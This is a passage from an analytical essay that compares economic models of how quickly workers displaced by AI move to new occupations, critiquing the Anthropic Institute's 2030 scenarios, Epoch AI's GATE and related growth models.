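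Other evidence supports the general idea that displaced workers make it harder for one another to find work. British miners did worse if they lost their jobs around the 1984 strike, when many others were looking. Levy Yeyati also cites a French experiment by Bruno Crépon and colleagues, in which helping some people search for jobs made it harder for others to find work. Those jobseekers were competing for vacancies, which is a different kind of crowding from a shortage of course places. It seems safe to conclude that faster displacement lowers the rate at which each worker finds new work. The rise from 8 to 26 per cent illustrates how large the effect could be, but it is not a forecast.

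### Why the rates differ so much

| | Rate per year | What counts as moving | Whose moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lehr and Restrepo | 1.8–3% | Leaving a disrupted job and earning full pay elsewhere | Workers in shrinking jobs and industries |
| Beraja and Zorzi | 10% | Any change of occupation | All American workers, around 1980 |
| Levy Yeyati | 126%, less when there is a queue | Finishing a course and having a job about six months later | Displaced workers in government-funded training |

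Much of the gap between the first two rows comes from different assumptions about people who leave. Lehr and Restrepo assume that leavers lose nothing, so they have to attribute lasting losses to people not leaving. Beraja and Zorzi assume that leavers permanently lose 18 per cent of their pay.

Including that loss in the earlier calculation for routine jobs raises the exit rate from 3 per cent a year to between 9 and 14 per cent, using the same earnings data. If pay in the disrupted jobs is 40 per cent behind, leavers are 18 per cent behind and the average original worker is 21 per cent behind, only 5 to 15 per cent of the original workers can still be in the disrupted jobs after 21 years. The range reflects rounding and whether the 18 per cent is converted to logarithms.

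The evidence on displaced workers favours something between the two. British miners who had found other work were still earning 20 per cent less after 15 years, so leaving a disrupted job does not restore people's pay at once. But many German workers lost little after a plant closure, so assuming a permanent loss of 18 per cent for everyone who switches would overstate their losses. If the truth does lie between the two, people probably leave disrupted jobs faster than 2.7 per cent a year, but take longer to recover their earnings than to leave.

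Levy Yeyati's rate is so much higher because it covers only what happens after workers have lost their jobs and enrolled on a course, whereas Lehr and Restrepo's includes people who spend twenty years in a declining occupation without ever being laid off. People who enrol are also likely to be keener or better placed to find work than those who don't. Levy Yeyati also counts trainees as successful if they find any job, even one that pays much less than their old one.

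Each rate is therefore meaningful only alongside the other assumptions of its own model. Combining the 2.7 per cent exit rate from Lehr and Restrepo with Beraja and Zorzi's 18 per cent pay loss would count much of the damage twice. Using the 10 per cent mobility rate while assuming that leavers earn full pay would miss most of the damage.

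## The Anthropic Institute's scenarios for 2030

Korinek and colleagues model what would happen to American jobs and pay if AI spread through office and professional work within a few years. They follow the labour market month by month to the start of 2030 in three scenarios (modest, substantial and extreme) and do not assign probabilities to them. In the modest scenario, workers switch to new kinds of work as easily as they did in the 2010s. In the other two, switching is harder by an amount that is largely a guess.

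### How many jobs have to move

The model divides all jobs into two groups. Cognitive occupations (management, professional, sales and office work) employed 62.4 per cent of American workers in 2025. Other occupations, such as construction, driving and care work, employed the rest. The model assumes that AI affects only the cognitive group and that everyone earns the same wage before AI arrives.

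The cognitive group includes nurses, teachers and shop cashiers as well as coders, so a coder who becomes a nurse stays in the group. However, Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?*, an interactive version of the model, gives coders becoming nurses as an example of a move to less exposed work.

Each scenario sets how much work AI does by 2030. By the paper's estimate, AI did 1.4 per cent of all tasks in the economy in mid-2026.

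| In 2030 | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of all tasks done with AI | 4% | 12% | 30% |
| Share of those that AI does alone | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| New cognitive tasks for people per 100 automated | 50 | 25 | 0 |
| Productivity gain on tasks done with AI | 35% | 57% | 123% |
| Target for cognitive jobs, compared with 2024 | −0.8% | −4.8% | −23% |

The target in the last row, calculated here from the paper's formula, is the number of people the cognitive occupations would employ if workers could switch freely and everyone still earned the same wage. To find it, Korinek and colleagues start with the other occupations. As AI makes the economy richer, people want more building work and more care, so employers in those occupations want more workers. The labour force is fixed, so the other occupations can gain workers only from the cognitive ones. For small changes, target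 employment in the other occupations grows by about

*s* × *p* × (1 − *r*) + ½ × *s* × (1 − *p*) × *g*.

Here *s* is the share of tasks done with AI, *p* is the share of those tasks that AI does alone, *r* is the number of new tasks per automated task, and *g* is the productivity gain in logarithms. The first term is the work that people lose to AI, minus new tasks. The second is the time saved when AI helps a person work faster. Only half of that time becomes free for other work, because the task gets cheaper and customers buy more of it.

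In the substantial scenario the two terms are 6.75 and 0.7 per cent, which add up to about 7.4 per cent (7.9 per cent in the exact solution). The cognitive group is larger, so it shrinks by a smaller percentage, 4.8. In the extreme scenario the other occupations would have to grow by 39 per cent, so about 14 per cent of the labour force would have to move, roughly half of them in the final year.

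### From quitting to hiring

Each month, employers of cognitive workers compare their staff with the number they want at the current wage. If they have too many, they first stop replacing people who quit. In normal times 0.63 per cent of cognitive workers quit each month, though fewer quit when jobs are hard to find. Employers lay people off only if the surplus is larger than the number of people who quit.

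In the substantial scenario, the target for cognitive jobs never falls by much more than 0.2 per cent a month. Enough workers should quit to achieve that decline with few or no layoffs, so unemployment rises mainly because people who leave cognitive jobs find fewer openings to return to. Young Americans in exposed occupations have already faced a similar slowdown in hiring.

In the last year of the extreme scenario, the target falls by about 1.2 per cent a month, roughly twice the normal quit rate, so employers have to lay people off. The model treats cognitive work as a single pool of jobs with no openings in any month with layoffs, so nobody who is unemployed can return to cognitive work in those months. In reality, some firms in a shrinking line of work keep hiring while others cut staff, so the scenario's unemployment is probably too high.

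Employers in the other occupations advertise enough jobs to replace people who quit and to close part of the gap between their current workforce and their target. The number of people they hire depends on both openings (*V*) and searchers (*S*):

hires = 0.76 × *S* × *V* / (*S*^1.27 + *V*^1.27)^(1/1.27).

Hires can never exceed 76 per cent of the number of searchers or openings, whichever is smaller. Unemployed cognitive workers who look outside their own group each count as only a fraction of a searcher, called the search discount. At a discount of 0.17, 100 of them count as 17 searchers who already belong to the other occupations.

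### Where the search discount comes from

The value of 0.17 comes from 2010 to 2019 data in the Current Population Survey, a household survey. Among unemployed people who found work, 19 per cent of those from cognitive occupations took a job in the other group, and 11 per cent of those from the other group took a cognitive job. The odds of switching were therefore 19 to 81, or 0.23, for people from cognitive occupations and 11 to 89, or 0.12, for people from the other group.

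These odds depend on how hard it is to switch and on which group is hiring more. If the other occupations hire faster, the odds of moving into them go up and the odds of moving out go down by the same factor. Multiplying the two odds cancels out the difference in hiring and leaves the square of the search discount:

√(0.23 × 0.12) = 0.17.

The calculation assumes that switching is equally hard in both directions. An engineer can presumably become a delivery driver more easily than a driver can become an engineer. If so, 0.17 is too low for displaced cognitive workers, and the model overstates how hard it is for them to switch, even in the modest scenario.

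Korinek and colleagues nevertheless lower the discount to 0.08 in the substantial scenario and 0.04 in the extreme one, partly because managers and professionals leave cognitive work less often than sales and office staff do. A discount fitted to managers and professionals alone would be about 0.09. If those are the workers AI displaces, this reason nearly justifies the 0.08 in the substantial scenario.

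The other reason is that many people would be trying to switch at once, which seems to have hurt British miners too. But the hiring formula already reduces each person's chances when many searchers compete for few openings, so also lowering the discount may count some of that crowding twice. No measurement supports choosing 0.04 over 0.02 or 0.06.

### Posting speed and wage rigidity

Posting speed is the share of the gap in the other occupations that employers advertise each month. It is 10 per cent in the modest scenario, 25 per cent in the substantial and 50 per cent in the extreme. These values are also assumptions, meant to reflect how quickly growing occupations can recruit and train people. If the target stayed fixed and employers filled every opening, half the gap would close in about seven months in the modest scenario and one month in the extreme.

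Posting speed and the search discount therefore have opposite effects on how fast displaced workers find work. In more severe scenarios, displaced workers find it harder to switch, but employers elsewhere create openings faster. The last two rows of the table follow from the limit of 0.76 hires per searcher.

| | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search discount | 0.17 | 0.08 | 0.04 |
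| Posting speed per month | 10% | 25% | 50% |
| Highest possible monthly chance of switching group | 13% | 6% | 3% |
| Shortest possible half-life for those who can only switch | 5 months | 11 months | 22 months |

Faster posting offsets little of the effect of the lower search discount. The extreme scenario's figures for 2030 imply that an unemployed cognitive worker has roughly a 2.7 per cent chance of switching group in a given month, which is already close to the maximum. With the same numbers of employed and unemployed people, cutting the posting speed to 10 per cent would lower that chance to about 2 per cent. Raising the search discount back to 0.17 would increase it to about 10 per cent.

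Wage rigidity is 0.5 a year in all three scenarios, which means that in a year cognitive pay moves halfway to the level at which employers would want to employ everyone attached to cognitive work. If pay had to fall 20 per cent relative to other work to reach that level, it would fall by about 11 per cent in the first year.

The evidence on wage rigidity is mixed. People who keep their jobs seldom take pay cuts, which suggests a value near 0.9, but pay for new hires adjusts much more freely. Korinek and colleagues chose a value in between because pay cuts became more common in large shocks such as those of 2009 and 2020. Handloom weavers' pay collapsed, but base pay in AI-exposed jobs has hardly changed so far.

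### The results

| Start of 2030 | No AI | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDP, compared with no AI | – | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| GDP growth over the previous year | 2.0% | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
| Average wage, compared with no AI | – | +0.7% | +2.1% | +9.7% |
| Cognitive wage, compared with no AI | – | +0.4% | −0.3% | −11.5% |
| Wage in other occupations, compared with no AI | – | +1.1% | +5.9% | +33.6% |
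| Cognitive employment since mid-2026 | 0% | −0.5% | −3.9% | −21.5% |
| Unemployment, cognitive workers | 2.9% | 2.9% | 4.5% | 17.9% |
| Unemployment, all workers | 3.8% | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |
| Labour's share of income | 60.0% | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |

In the substantial scenario, about 70 per cent of the necessary moves between occupations have happened by 2030. An Anthropic chart whose figures match this scenario shows cognitive occupations losing jobs equal to 2.5 per cent of all workers by that year. Of all workers, 1.8 per cent have moved to other occupations and 0.7 per cent still need to move.

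In the extreme scenario, cognitive occupations lose jobs equal to about 13 per cent of the labour force, while other occupations gain jobs equal to only about 5 per cent. The remaining 8 per cent of the labour force is added to unemployment. Cognitive employment falls by an average of 6.9 per cent a year, slightly faster than handloom weaving shrank between 1820 and 1850, and cognitive occupations employ a far larger share of the workforce than weaving ever did.

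Total pay in the extreme scenario is almost the same as it would have been without AI, while income from capital is 81 per cent higher. Cognitive workers as a group earn 31 per cent less, and workers in other occupations gain nearly the same amount. Korinek and colleagues calculate that a transfer of about 9 per cent of GDP would restore cognitive workers' income and leave everyone else more than 20 per cent better off. They note that governments have never made transfers of that size in response to a new technology.

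The scenarios barely differ until 2027, so recent labour market data cannot yet show which is closest to what is happening. Korinek told Axios (*New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy*, 2026) that the next year or two should show how fast AI is improving and spreading.

### What the public expects

In August 2026 Korinek and colleagues surveyed 10,980 American adults about AI and fed their answers into the model. The typical respondent expected AI to be able to handle six of eight listed tasks by 2030, from writing routine emails to making a Nobel-level discovery, but expected people to use it for only 40 per cent of the work it could do. They thought someone who lost a job to AI and needed a new occupation would take about eight months to find work.

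The researchers ran the model separately for each of the 3,259 people who answered every question. The median results were close to the substantial scenario, with GDP 8.6 per cent higher than without AI, cognitive employment down 4.2 per cent and overall unemployment at 4.6 per cent. Opinions varied widely, and the fall in cognitive employment ranged from 1 to 9 per cent for the middle half of respondents. These figures are the model's results for the public's assumptions about AI, since the survey did not ask anyone to predict unemployment directly.

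The conversion from months to a search discount is doubtful. The questionnaire told people that a normal job search takes three months, and the researchers treated an answer of three months as a discount of 0.17 and an answer of eight months as about 0.064. But three months is the usual time to find any job, whereas in the model's normal conditions, a cognitive worker who could take only a job in the other group would need more than two years on average. The model therefore makes switching much slower than most respondents probably meant, and may overstate the unemployment that their answers imply.

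### Where the model conflicts with past episodes

The model conflicts most clearly with past episodes on pay. In the model, a displaced worker who switches group immediately earns the same as everyone else in the new group. In the extreme scenario, that is about 50 per cent more than cognitive workers who kept their jobs earn. British miners who found other work, by contrast, took lasting pay cuts. Korinek and colleagues acknowledge this simplification and cite research on the earnings losses of displaced workers. Anthropic reports that reviewers criticised the model for giving only a coarse picture of the costs of displacement, because it does not follow individuals.

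In the model, everyone who changes group goes through unemployment, and nobody stops looking for work. In past episodes, many displaced workers stayed on at lower pay or left the labour force. An unemployment forecast that leaves out these outcomes could be too high even if the harm to workers is greater than the model implies.

The model also leaves out cohort replacement. It divides new entrants to the labour force among the two groups and the unemployed in proportion to their existing sizes, whereas many young people in earlier disruptions avoided the shrinking line of work. The omission could matter a great deal in the substantial scenario, where only 2.5 per cent of workers need to move. If 2 per cent of workers retire each year, newcomers would take over cognitive jobs equal to about 4 per cent of all employment between mid-2026 and 2030. If three in five of those newcomers found work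 in the other occupations instead, no established worker would have to switch. In the extreme scenario, cohort replacement could cover less than a third of the lost jobs.

The scenarios treat the United States as one labour market, but coal closures and Chinese imports did lasting damage to local economies. This simplification may matter less for workers exposed to AI in large cities.

In the model, lost income does not reduce spending, so layoffs cannot cause further layoffs the way they did in American coal counties. But the model also omits the extra demand from building data centres, so adding all the missing effects on spending would not necessarily raise unemployment in 2030.

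According to Anthropic, some reviewers questioned whether exposed occupations would shrink at all, and some thought the extreme scenario was better read as a thought experiment. Others thought the modest scenario understated what the data already show.

### A model with permanent unemployment

Unemployment in the Anthropic Institute's model is temporary, because the targets for the two groups always add up to normal employment. In Wang and Wong's model, by contrast, employment falls by 23 per cent in the long run, with about half of the loss in the first five years (*Artificial Intelligence and Technological Unemployment*, 2025).

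Their model has a single labour market with no separate occupations, so nobody has to learn a new trade. AI improves by learning from the people who use it at work, but its capability also decays as errors appear:

annual growth of AI capability = 0.632 × (share of the labour force in work) − 0.462.

As AI becomes more capable, employers more often get the chance to replace a worker with it. Each replacement leaves fewer people for AI to learn from, which slows its improvement. AI stops improving when the two terms are equal, which happens when 73 per cent of the labour force is in work (0.462 / 0.632). The model starts with 95 per cent in work, so employment falls by 23 per cent and stays at that lower level.

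In Wang and Wong's model, long-run unemployment comes from short jobs rather than slow job search. The average job lasts less than six months, while unemployed people find work in about nine weeks on average, faster than before AI. In the Anthropic Institute's extreme scenario, by contrast, people stay unemployed because they struggle to switch occupations. Better retraining could help there, but in Wang and Wong's model faster job finding would not change long-run employment. It would give AI more workers to learn from, and AI would then replace people more often until employment returned to 73 per cent.

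The 23 per cent figure is poorly supported. Wang and Wong base the learning rate on a typical setting for training neural networks, 0.001, though the setting commonly ranges from 0.0001 to 0.01. They base the decay rate on Moore's law, the rule of thumb that computing power doubles about every 18 months. Neither measures how quickly AI learns from employees. Doubling the setting to 0.002 would raise the long-run employment loss to about 60 per cent, while cutting the setting by a third would prevent AI from improving at all.

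One of their checks on the model also seems mistaken. They report that output grows by 7.08 per cent in the model, in line with a Goldman Sachs forecast of 7 per cent. But the model's figure is an annual rate, which doubles output in ten years, while the Goldman Sachs figure is the total addition to world GDP over a decade.

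## Growth and takeoff models in which workers move at once or never

In the Anthropic Institute's model, by Korinek and colleagues, displaced workers have to search for jobs in other occupations. In most models of how fast AI could make the whole economy grow, a worker who loses a task to AI starts another one immediately, without searching. One of these models also has a setting in which displaced workers never move.

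### From computing power to output

That model is *GATE* (2025), a simulation of the world economy by the research group Epoch AI. In it, investment in AI automates tasks, automation raises output, and the output funds more investment.

Spending on chips, chip design and better algorithms raises "effective compute", the amount of calculation available, scaled up for improvements in software. Some of this compute trains new AI systems and the rest runs them.

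More training compute lets AI do more tasks. GATE ranks all the world's work from easiest to hardest for AI, and starts with the first 10 per cent automated. By default, automating everything takes 10^36.5 effective calculations of training, about 60 billion times the largest training run at the start of 2025. AI automates the remaining 90 per cent of tasks over roughly the last six tenfold increases in compute, or about 15 per cent of all tasks per increase. The compute needed to automate everything is very uncertain, and users can set it anywhere from 10^33 to 10^41.

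Each automated task then gets "digital workers". Their number is the compute assigned to the task divided by the compute needed to match one person. GATE combines the amounts of all the tasks (*T*ᵢ) into a single measure of labour:

*T* = (∫ *T*ᵢ^ρ d*i*)^(1/ρ).

At the default value of ρ, −0.65, the elasticity of substitution across tasks is about 0.6, so scarce tasks hold output back. Labour and the stock of other capital (*K*) then produce output:

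*Y* = *A* × *T*^0.65 × *K*^0.35.

*A* is constant, because GATE leaves out technical progress outside AI.

In GATE, an imaginary planner divides output between consumption, AI and other capital to maximize an average household's wellbeing over time. The model has no wages or prices, so it cannot show what happens to a displaced worker's pay.

### The two labour settings

People (*L*ᵢ) and digital workers (*N*ᵢ) are perfect substitutes in a task that AI can do:

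*T*ᵢ = *L*ᵢ + *N*ᵢ if AI can do the task, and *T*ᵢ = *L*ᵢ if it cannot.

In the default setting, the planner can move anyone to any task at no cost. GATE therefore only has to keep track of the total workforce, which grows at a rate *g* of 0.25 per cent a year:

*L*(*t*) = *L*(0) e^(*gt*).

The planner spreads these people evenly over the tasks that AI cannot do. If AI can do a share *f* of all tasks, each remaining task has *L* / (1 − *f*) workers. With 30 per cent of tasks automated, that is 43 per cent more than if nobody had moved. With half automated it is twice as many, and with 90 per cent, ten times as many.

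In the other setting, every task keeps its own workforce, whether or not AI can do it:

*L*ᵢ(*t*) = *L*ᵢ(0) e^(*gt*).

The paper describes these displaced workers as people who "permanently exit the labor force". In its equations, however, they keep working at their old task, and their work is added to the AI's. This makes almost no difference to output once a task has thousands of digital workers for each person, but it does affect output while there are still few digital workers.

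The second setting is also stricter than any past episode because it assumes that new workers enter automated tasks in the same proportions as before. This rules out cohort replacement, which accounted for much of the adjustment in English bootmaking and American manufacturing. If displaced adults never changed jobs but young people avoided automated work, the outcome would lie between the two settings.

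The paper leaves out intermediate cases because they complicate the planner's decisions. If moving takes time, the planner has to consider which tasks AI will take over next, since there is little point in retraining a clerk as a translator if AI will be translating two years later. The best pace of investment in AI and the best allocation of workers then depend on each other.

A constant reallocation rate, *a*, would remove part of this difficulty. Let *S* be the number of people still in automated tasks. Ignoring population growth,

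d*S*/d*t* = (*L* − *S*) × (d*f*/d*t*) / (1 − *f*) − *a* × *S*.

The first term counts people whose tasks AI has just learned to do, and the second counts those who move to other work. A rate of zero gives GATE's strict setting, and an infinite rate gives its default. The planner would still have to allow for *S* when choosing how fast to automate, but would not have to choose where each worker goes.

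The economists Seth Benzell and Andrey Fradkin discussed the model in the podcast episode *Techno-prophets try macroeconomics* and found neither assumption satisfying. Epoch AI acknowledges in its documentation that neither is realistic, and offers the pair as a simple way to test how much slow reallocation matters.

### What the simulations show

The published results do not settle that question. *AI and explosive growth redux* (Potlogea and Ho, 2025) compares the default model with a version that has three add-ons, which are optional obstacles to growth.

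| | Default | All three add-ons |
|---|---|---|
| Displaced workers | Move at once | Never move |
| Spending on AI research | Counts in full | Each dollar counts as ten cents |
| Investors' expectations | Certain that AI can automate everything | Even odds that it stops at 30% of tasks |
| Growth in world output | Above 20% a year with 30% of tasks automated | 12% a year with 40% automated |
| When growth passes 30% a year | With about 50–70% automated | Around full automation |

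A growth rate of 12 per cent is about the highest that East Asian economies reached in the twentieth century, so growth is unusually fast even in the slower version. Potlogea and Ho concluded that the obstacles slowed growth less than they had expected.

They do not treat these figures as forecasts. The default model has world output growing by 23 per cent in 2027, which they consider extremely unlikely. Benzell and Fradkin put the chance at around one in a thousand. Comparing the two versions is more useful than either growth rate, but Potlogea and Ho switched on all three add-ons together, so their results do not show how much of the slowdown comes from workers who never move.

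They did test the other two add-ons without the labour setting, but reported only the effect on investment. In the default model, the planner starts by spending 24 per cent of world output on AI. The research add-on barely changes this figure, but adding uncertainty lowers it to about 15 per cent. So at least some of the slowdown in growth is probably unrelated to labour.

By the time AI has automated 40 per cent of tasks, however, the planner knows that full automation will come, because the only alternative was a limit of 30 per cent. Uncertainty can then affect growth only through the investment that the planner held back earlier, while the research and labour add-ons still apply in full. This suggests that immobile workers could account for a substantial part of the gap at that point, but it doesn't show how large a part.

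Neither the paper's discussion of its results nor the documentation gives a growth figure for a run that changes only the labour setting, though the production equations are simple enough to calculate its direct effect by hand. The documentation lists the assumptions that Epoch AI has found to matter most: the compute needed for full automation, how early automation begins on the way there, and the returns to research on chips and software. Labour mobility is not on the list, but this is only weak evidence that it matters little, because the list covers the model's numerical parameters and the labour setting is a switch. Epoch AI said it planned to publish a fuller sensitivity analysis.

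A user could flip the switch in the online simulator but would need to check the result of a single run. Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job* describes the model as having over forty parameters and add-ons that can make it "especially unstable".

The result of such a run is also hard to predict, because the planner would adjust investment. If people cannot move into the remaining tasks, those tasks are scarcer and automating them is worth more, which encourages investment in AI. But output is lower, so there is less to invest.

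### Models in which displaced workers find new tasks at once

Tom Davidson's compute-centric takeoff model, written for the funder Open Philanthropy in 2023, was an earlier attempt to link computing power to automation and growth. Ryan Greenblatt, who reviewed GATE, thought GATE was better than such earlier models at showing how money earned from automation pays for more chip factories.

Davidson's model treats labour much as GATE's default does. It assigns people to tasks to maximise output at each date, so people displaced from one task start another immediately. Davidson's median estimate was that AI would take about three years to go from being able to do 20 per cent of cognitive tasks to all of them. If displaced workers moved at the rates at which established handloom weavers left their trade, only 7 to 25 per cent would have moved in that time.

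In a 2026 successor, Davidson, Halperin, Houlden and Korinek examine when automating AI research would make growth explosive. The paper is about the supply of research, so it hardly covers what happens to displaced clerks and drivers.

Korinek and Donghyun Suh's *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (2024) considers AI that eventually performs every task people can do. Workers are interchangeable, earn the same wage and move freely out of automated tasks. Displaced workers crowd into the remaining tasks, and if automation outpaces investment in capital, everyone's pay falls before AI can do all the work. If workers could not move, the displaced would bear the losses, while people in the remaining tasks would be scarce and probably better paid. The mobility assumption therefore affects who loses as well as how fast output grows.

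Much more cautious forecasts also rely on workers moving. Daron Acemoglu expects AI to add less than 2 per cent to American GDP over ten years, an estimate that Potlogea and Ho cite as the sceptical end of the debate. In *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024), he multiplies the share of economic activity that AI will affect by the average saving in cost:

4.6 per cent × 14.4 per cent = 0.66 per cent higher productivity.

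Replacing workers to cut costs raises total output only if those workers find jobs elsewhere. Suppose software that costs £20,000 a year replaces a clerk who earned £30,000. Acemoglu's method counts a gain of £10,000, which is correct if the clerk goes on to produce £30,000 worth of something else. If the clerk stays out of work, the firm produces the same amount as before, but the economy loses whatever else the £20,000 of resources used for the software could have produced. If displaced workers are slow to find new jobs, a small gain of this kind could be a loss in the first few years.

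### Mobility as a range of tasks

Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, limits where workers can go instead of how fast they can get there. The amount of any task that the economy completes is

*X* = *L* + *Q* / *α*,

where *L* is the number of people doing it, *Q* is the compute assigned to it and *α* is the compute needed to match one person. Every worker has one skill, and each skill covers a fixed set of tasks. Workers move freely within their set and can never leave it. If each skill covers a single task, nobody can move, as in GATE's strict setting. If one skill covers everything, workers can go anywhere, as in its default.

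How abruptly workers have to move depends on what limits AI. If compute is scarce, AI takes over a task gradually. Pay for the affected skill falls along with the price of compute, and workers gradually move to the other tasks they can do. They move slowly only because automation is slow. If compute is plentiful and better algorithms are the constraint, AI can take over a task suddenly. Employment in that task then drops at once, and pay may jump up or down. When AI takes over the last task a group of workers can do, their pay falls to the cost of the compute that could replace them.

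A low reallocation rate would do the most harm in the second case, when many people need new work at once. Restrepo calls that transition risky and points to his work with Lehr on how to help workers through it.

Restrepo also shows that total wages never fall below their level before AI. If they did, a small group with the same mix of skills as the whole workforce could stop using AI and produce what it used to, which would be worth more than its current pay. Competition would already have closed that gap. The proof works even if nobody can change task, because the group contains every skill in its original proportion. But it assumes that everyone has a job and that compute and human skill are the only scarce resources. People with particular skills can also suffer large losses even when total wages rise.

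### Whether fast-growing AI labour makes human mobility unimportant

Growth modellers can defend their simple treatment of workers by pointing to how fast AI labour could grow. Potlogea and Ho argue that this growth in AI labour drives explosive economic growth in a range of standard models. In GATE, the human workforce grows by 0.25 per cent a year, while the number of digital workers rises with every improvement in chips, software and chip production. Moving people out of automated tasks adds a limited number of workers to the remaining tasks, and more compute eventually automates those tasks too.

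Restrepo's long-run result is the extreme version of this argument. He calls a task a bottleneck if output can keep growing only if the economy does more of the task or the task becomes ever more valuable. Food and energy production may be examples. If AI can do every task and compute grows without limit, the economy eventually automates every bottleneck. Output then grows at the same rate as compute, and labour's share of income shrinks towards zero. Where people work still affects output, but by an ever smaller percentage.

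GATE's results depend heavily on compute growing quickly. The compute available for running AI at the start of 2025 would support about 10 trillion digital workers on the easiest tasks, but only about 10,000 on the hardest, even if AI could already do them. Matching the world's 3.6 billion workers on the hardest tasks would take about 360,000 times as much compute. Until compute grows that much, output depends on how many people do the work that AI can't do or can't yet do cheaply.

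Many economists expect these bottleneck tasks to hold growth back for longer than GATE allows. Fradkin gives housing and clinical trials as examples that would be hard to speed up in two years. Benzell objects that GATE uses one elasticity for every pair of tasks, so trimming a hedge can substitute for driving a bus as easily as any task can for another. A model that uses an average elasticity could miss a few tasks that the economy can hardly do without.

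In a review published by Epoch AI, the economist Ben Golub makes the related criticism that GATE keeps fixed how well people and AI complement each other, although this will change as AI improves. He also notes that GATE leaves out new tasks, such as taking part in trials of drugs that AI has developed. New tasks would give displaced workers more jobs to move into, but they would also make the economy depend on human labour for longer, so how fast workers moved would matter for longer too.

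Potlogea and Ho reply that they tried much lower values of ρ, which make the remaining tasks a tighter constraint, and that growth usually still accelerated sharply. This is a fair answer to the claim that bottlenecks make rapid growth impossible, but it is less convincing about labour because, as the GATE paper explains, slow reallocation and hard-to-replace tasks make each other worse. The run in which workers never move kept ρ at its default value, so it did not test the two together.

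GATE probably also makes the last tasks too easy to automate. The documentation says the model leaves out obstacles specific to certain tasks, such as the need for robots in physical work. *On Not Feeling the AGI*, a commentary on the model, objects that it omits regulatory, legal and social barriers. Tasks protected by such barriers could need people long after AI has taken over most office work.

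The modellers' defence therefore works best if full automation follows soon after partial automation. Output would then depend little on how fast people moved, even though most displaced workers would still not have found new work when AI became able to do everything. If physical or legally protected work were not automated for twenty years, the economy would need people to move into it, and a model in which they all moved in the first year would overstate growth for much of that time.

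## Which results depend most on adjustment speed

GATE has no setting for a historical reallocation rate, and Korinek and colleagues did not try one in the Anthropic Institute's model. Applying constant reallocation rates to the displacement in their extreme scenario gives a rough idea of what the results would have been.

The rates in the table come from the models fitted to past displacement. The third and fourth columns assume that everyone loses their old work on the first day. In the extreme scenario, AI displaces most people late, so the last column counts only the time from when each worker loses their work to the start of 2030.

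| Rate per year | Where it comes from | Moved after 3.5 years | Moved after 10 years | Moved by 2030 on the extreme scenario's timetable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.8% | Chinese imports | 6% | 16% | 2% |
| 2.7% | Routine jobs | 9% | 24% | 3% |
| 3% | Colombian trade reform | 10% | 26% | 3% |
| 10% | All US changes of occupation, around 1980 | 30% | 63% | 10% |
| 20% | Rate that would justify Colombia's fast reform | 50% | 86% | 19% |

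This is an illustration, because the rates measure different things. The lowest three come from Lehr and Restrepo, who assume that people who leave a disrupted job immediately earn full pay elsewhere. Korinek and colleagues assume the same, so these three rates fit their model best. The 10 per cent rate includes moves that cancel out, and the 20 per cent rate is not an estimate of how fast anyone moved.

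### How many people would have to move

In the extreme scenario, AI does 30 per cent of all tasks by 2030. It does nine-tenths of these alone and saves some labour on the rest. The share of all labour that it frees is

0.30 × (1 − 0.1 × e^(−0.4)) = 0.28.

Employment in the remaining tasks has to grow by 39 per cent (1/0.72 − 1) for everyone to have work, which is why the target for cognitive jobs falls to 23 per cent below its 2024 level.

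Nearly all of that fall comes between mid-2026 and the start of 2030. The cognitive workforce would have to shrink by about 7.4 per cent a year to keep up, while the routine share of employment in Beraja and Zorzi's model falls by 0.9 per cent a year.

Even the 23 per cent figure leaves out much of the disruption. AI frees labour equal to 45 per cent of the cognitive workforce. About half of the displaced workers move to other cognitive tasks, and in the model they move immediately, without a search or a pay cut. For example, a paralegal whose document reviews disappear might become a sales manager the same day. If moves within cognitive work also took time, nearly twice as many people would be in transition.

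In the published extreme scenario, over a third of the workers who have to leave cognitive work have found other jobs by 2030. A constant reallocation rate would have to be between 40 and 50 per cent a year to produce that result. That is more than twice any rate in the table, even though the scenario is meant to make switching hard. The difference is partly because the scenario's displaced workers are unemployed and looking for work, while Lehr and Restrepo's rates include people who stay in a declining job for decades.

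At the rates in the table, 81 to 98 per cent of displaced workers would not yet have moved by 2030. If they were all unemployed, and employers had cut as many cognitive jobs as in the published scenario, overall unemployment would be 14 to 16 per cent instead of 11.9. But in Lehr and Restrepo's model, workers who have not moved keep working at lower wages. Whether they become unemployed or earn less depends on how rigid wages are.

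### Low pay or unemployment

Korinek and colleagues reran the extreme scenario with wage rigidity ranging from 0, where pay for cognitive work adjusts at once, to 0.9, where it moves only a tenth of the way each year. The percentages for GDP and wages are relative to an economy without AI.

| Extreme scenario, start of 2030 | Rigidity 0 | 0.5 (published scenario) | 0.75 | 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
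| Unemployment, cognitive workers | 2.6% | 17.9% | 21.7% | 24.0% |
| Unemployment, all workers | 3.1% | 11.9% | 13.9% | 15.2% |
| Cognitive wage | −42.2% | −11.5% | −2.9% | +2.8% |
| Wage in other occupations | +70.1% | +33.6% | +25.8% | +21.1% |
| Average wage of people in work | +1.6% | +9.7% | +11.1% | +11.9% |
| Cognitive employment since mid-2026 | −1.3% | −21.5% | −25.9% | −28.5% |
| GDP | +36.6% | +32.4% | +30.5% | +29.2% |

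Depending on the assumed adjustment speed, unemployment among cognitive workers ranges from below its normal rate to 24 per cent, while GDP changes by only about seven percentage points. The model's unemployment forecast is therefore much more sensitive to this assumption than its GDP forecast. Korinek and colleagues acknowledge that economists have no agreed value for the adjustment speed.

The average wage rises with wage rigidity because layoffs remove badly paid cognitive workers from the average, so it is a misleading measure here. Total pay, which counts the unemployed as earning nothing, is about 2 per cent higher than without AI when wages are fully flexible and about 1 per cent lower when rigidity is 0.9.

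With fully flexible wages, almost no cognitive workers change occupation, even though other occupations pay nearly three times as much. This is because only unemployed people look for work in the model. Employed workers quit more often when jobs are easier to find, but not when other jobs pay better. Handloom weavers stayed at their looms as their pay collapsed, but many of their children left the trade, and a threefold pay gap would surely tempt many office workers too. The 42 per cent pay cut is therefore probably too large, because workers leaving for better pay would reduce competition for cognitive jobs.

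The choice of rigidity matters far less in the substantial scenario. Raising rigidity from 0.5 to 0.9 increases cognitive unemployment from 4.5 to 5.4 per cent and lowers the GDP gain from 8.3 to 7.7 per cent.

### Ease of switching

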